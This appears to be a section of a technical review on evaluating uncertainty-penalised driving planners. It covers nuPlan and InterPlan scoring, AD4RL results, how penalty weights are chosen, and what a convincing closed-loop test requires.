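nuPlan started as a reaction against open-loop testing. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, announced 1,500 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with a simulator to go with it. In a later competition, most of the entries did well in open loop and much worse in closed loop, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

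A test scene lasts 15 seconds, and its score has the form

score = pass-or-fail checks × weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort

Each check is worth 1 or 0, so a single at-fault collision makes the scene's score zero. The other checks cover leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and standing still for too long. The benchmark score is the average over all scenes, which can hide dangerous driving. For example, a policy that scores 95 in 98 scenes and has at-fault collisions in the other two averages 93.1, which is higher than a slower policy that scores 92 in all 100.

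Researchers use several sets of scenes. The validation set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 14 types. Two smaller sets each take 20 scenes of each type from the public test data, one at random and the other for difficulty. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) selected the difficult scenes by running PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner, on 100 scenes of each type and keeping the 20 with the lowest scores.

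One planner can score low on a scene that isn't difficult in any useful sense. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 scenes in Val14 on which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation was at fault, for example because the car started off the road or an object appeared from nowhere. In another eight, an IDM driver did something unrealistic, such as running a red light. Thirteen were ordinary scenes in which the planner got stuck or cut a corner. The other ten were collisions, six with pedestrians whose recorded paths were being replayed and four at merges where IDM drivers ignored the neighbouring lane. The hard test set uses different scenes, but the same selection method could easily have filled it with similar ones.

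Hard scenes aren't necessarily unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity matters more than difficulty when testing an uncertainty penalty. The scenes are selected without being compared with the training data, so a policy may have trained on hundreds like them. *Shift & Drift* (2026) rates the risk of overlap between nuPlan's training and test scenes as high, and proposes a benchmark of 1,182 scenes from aerial recordings in the United States and Germany.

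InterPlan comes closer to testing unfamiliar situations. Hallgarten and colleagues built it by changing 80 nuPlan scenes, ten for each of eight types. They added roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles and pedestrians who step out as the tested car approaches, or moved the destination so the car has to change lanes. Some other drivers are assertive and brake only once the tested car is fully in their lane. Scoring follows nuPlan's method, except that the weighted average also includes the share of required lane changes completed, and a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

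None of the planners was trained on the altered scenes. PDM-Closed fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on these scenes, and the learned planners did worse, with GameFormer falling from 75 to 11 and DTPP from 73 to 25. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its 92 is due more to how seldom nuPlan's scenes require a lane change than to how well it drives.

Each type has only ten scenes, so a single scene can change that type's score by 10 points and the overall score by 1.25. ICDP, the policy of Selim and colleagues, led the best earlier planner by less than 1.25 points overall and by less than 10 in scenes where pedestrians crossed unexpectedly. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds 80 more rare scenes, made with InterPlan's own tools from ten base scenes and eight templates, but its results are not interchangeable with the original scores.

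### AD4RL and other SUMO scenarios

SUMO is a traffic simulator in which simple rules control the cars. It can run thousands of vehicles, so it suits research on traffic flow, such as the on-ramp study. That study also used SUMO to generate the training data, so the policy met the same kind of driver in training and testing. The researchers varied the amount of traffic and the share of connected vehicles, but did not add any kind of event that was missing from the training data.

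AD4RL uses SUMO to compare offline learning methods. It has 19 datasets of about a million transitions each, for a motorway, a road that loses lanes, and a road with slow cars to overtake. One dataset contains real recordings from US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. The others come from simulated drivers, ranging from random to fully trained. To put returns on a common scale, Lee and colleagues define a normalised score,

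(return − return of a random policy) / (return of the online-trained policy − return of a random policy)

so 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as training in the simulator.

EDAC, one of the seven methods tested, relies on disagreement among an ensemble of critics. The table shows its returns beside those of behaviour cloning.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, real recordings | 1,202 | 1,253 |
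| Motorway, random driving | 622 | 1,267 |
| Motorway, fully trained driver | 1,566 | 1,219 |
| Overtaking, random driving | 973 | 946 |
| Overtaking, fully trained driver | 1,712 | 946 |

On the random motorway data, EDAC seems to be twice as good as cloning, but its return hardly changes with the data. It was 946.17 on all six overtaking datasets, which suggests that training ended in the same fixed behaviour each time. A penalty that is too strong could cause this, but so could a fault in the training. Lee and colleagues report no other penalty weights and no collision rates, so their results don't show whether the penalty is the cause.

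### Choosing the penalty weight

Researchers cannot choose the penalty weight by maximising the predicted return, because a weight of zero would always give the highest prediction. In most studies, they instead compare weights through a series of test drives in the simulator, which an offline method should be able to do without.

Lu and colleagues show how much scores depend on this choice. MOPO's designers tried penalty weights of 1 and 5. Lu and colleagues searched a much wider range on 12 simulated robot datasets, and also varied the type of penalty, the rollout length and the number of models. The best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because different penalties have different scales. The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2, but every step of the search used returns from the simulator.

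Testing many weights and reporting the best score also inflates the result. Suppose ten weights all give a true success rate of 70 per cent, and each policy gets 30 test drives. The best of the ten will succeed in about 82 per cent of its drives on average, by luck alone. Selim and colleagues compared weights for their two rarity penalties using closed-loop scores on the random and hard nuPlan test sets, then reported ICDP's results on the same sets. With so few weights the effect is probably small, but reporting scores from scenes not used to choose the weights would have avoided it.

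One way to choose the weight offline is to set the scale from the recordings, as MPUR does by normalising its uncertainty and the on-ramp study does with its percentile cut-off. A given weight then has roughly the same meaning on another dataset. These rules need no simulator, but the designer still has to pick the weight or the percentile. A small change can have a large effect, as Ni and colleagues found when they lowered a similar threshold.

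The program can also adjust the weight during training to meet a fixed target. Lu and colleagues used one target for all 12 datasets and reached an average score of 49.0. This was 43 per cent higher than MOPO's average, about half the improvement achieved by the full search. Some of that gain must come from other changes, since they also lengthened the rollouts to 20 steps and used a better uncertainty measure. Using the better of two settings for each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but choosing between them again requires the simulator.

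Open-loop error is a poor guide for choosing the penalty weight. A stronger penalty keeps many policies closer to the recorded drivers, so the error tends to be lowest when the policy has stopped improving on their driving. Off-policy evaluation does not have this bias in principle, but its estimates are too noisy to distinguish between similar weights. Lu and colleagues leave off-policy evaluation to future work.

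A more limited check is to run each trained policy in the dynamics model and reject any penalty weight that lets the uncertainty rise far above its level on the recorded data. In the MPUR experiments, this would have ruled out a weight of zero. The check can't detect a weight that is too high, and it fails where the networks' predictions are wrong but their estimated uncertainty is low.

None of the driving studies described so far compared a penalty weight chosen by an offline rule with the best weight found in a simulator. Until one does, the practical course is to tune the weight on one set of simulated scenes, report results on another, and state how many drives the tuning took.

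### What a convincing test needs

The table compares the main driving studies that used uncertainty to make a learned policy or planner more cautious. UMBRELLA has two rows because Diehl and colleagues tested it in two settings. UMBRELLA's cautious variant has no penalty weight, so the ordinary version is the control.

| Study | Training data | Simulator | Does traffic react? | Control run without the penalty? | Unfamiliar situations tested separately? |
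|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henaff and colleagues, MPUR | I-80 recordings | I-80 replay | No | Yes | No |
| Diehl and colleagues, UMBRELLA on a motorway | I-80 recordings | I-80 replay | No | Yes | No |
| Diehl and colleagues, UMBRELLA at a junction | Simulated driving of mixed quality | CARLA | Yes | Yes | Yes, new starting situations |
| Zeng and colleagues | nuPlan recordings | nuPlan replay | No | No | No |
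| Selim and colleagues, ICDP | nuPlan recordings | nuPlan and InterPlan | Tested both ways | Only for the rarity penalties | InterPlan, without a control run |
| *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* | Simulated driving | SUMO | Yes | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, EDAC in AD4RL | US-101 recordings and simulated driving | SUMO | Yes | No | No |

Only UMBRELLA's junction test has a yes in all of the last three columns. Each planner had to turn left across traffic 30 times from familiar starting situations and 30 times from new ones. From familiar starts, the ordinary planner succeeded in 63 per cent of drives and the cautious one in 50 per cent. From new starts, the ordinary planner succeeded in 43 per cent and the cautious one in 53 per cent. One would hope for this pattern, in which caution helps in new situations even though it lowers success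 in familiar ones. Overall, the ordinary planner succeeded 32 times and the cautious one 31, so without the split, caution would have seemed to make no difference. But the gap in each group is only a few drives, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

A control run needs enough drives as well as the right comparison. A researcher needs about 1,140 independent drives per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a penalty halves the collision rate from 4 to 2 per cent. Val14 is just about large enough, but InterPlan, with 80 scenes, is far too small. Testing both policies on the same scenes helps somewhat. The researcher also needs to train each method several times, because two runs of the same method can differ by more than the penalty's effect.

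Tests should cover a range of penalty weights, with the control at one end. Henaff and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues and the on-ramp researchers each report only one weight. If a method fails at the only weight reported, readers can't tell whether the uncertainty estimate is bad or the weight is wrong. If a method works only in a narrow range of weights, a designer without a simulator is unlikely to find that range.

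To compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar scenes, researchers need a definition of "unfamiliar" that doesn't depend on the networks being tested. If they used the ensemble's own disagreement, an unfamiliar scene on which its members wrongly agreed would be counted as familiar, and the test would miss the failures it was meant to find. Researchers can avoid this by leaving a whole city or type of event out of the training data and treating scenes from it as unfamiliar. nuPlan would allow either approach because it covers four cities and labels scene types.

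The uncertainty estimate should be tested separately, on states that the trained policy reaches. In robot experiments by Lu and colleagues, estimates that ranked errors well on other recordings did worse on one robot once policies had learned to exploit the model. The same test would be easy in a driving simulator, where researchers can record the predicted uncertainty at each step as the policy drives and compare it with the difference between the predicted and actual traffic. For a critic, they can compare the predicted value with the return that followed. They should report both rank correlation and coverage, separately for familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

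Finally, tests should report both collisions and progress. The on-ramp study gives travel times but no collision figures, so a policy that saved time by driving dangerously would look like a success. An overall score can also hide a lack of progress. In InterPlan's lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed scored 62 out of 100, more than most of its competitors. The separate figures show that it avoided collisions in every scene but never reached the required lane.
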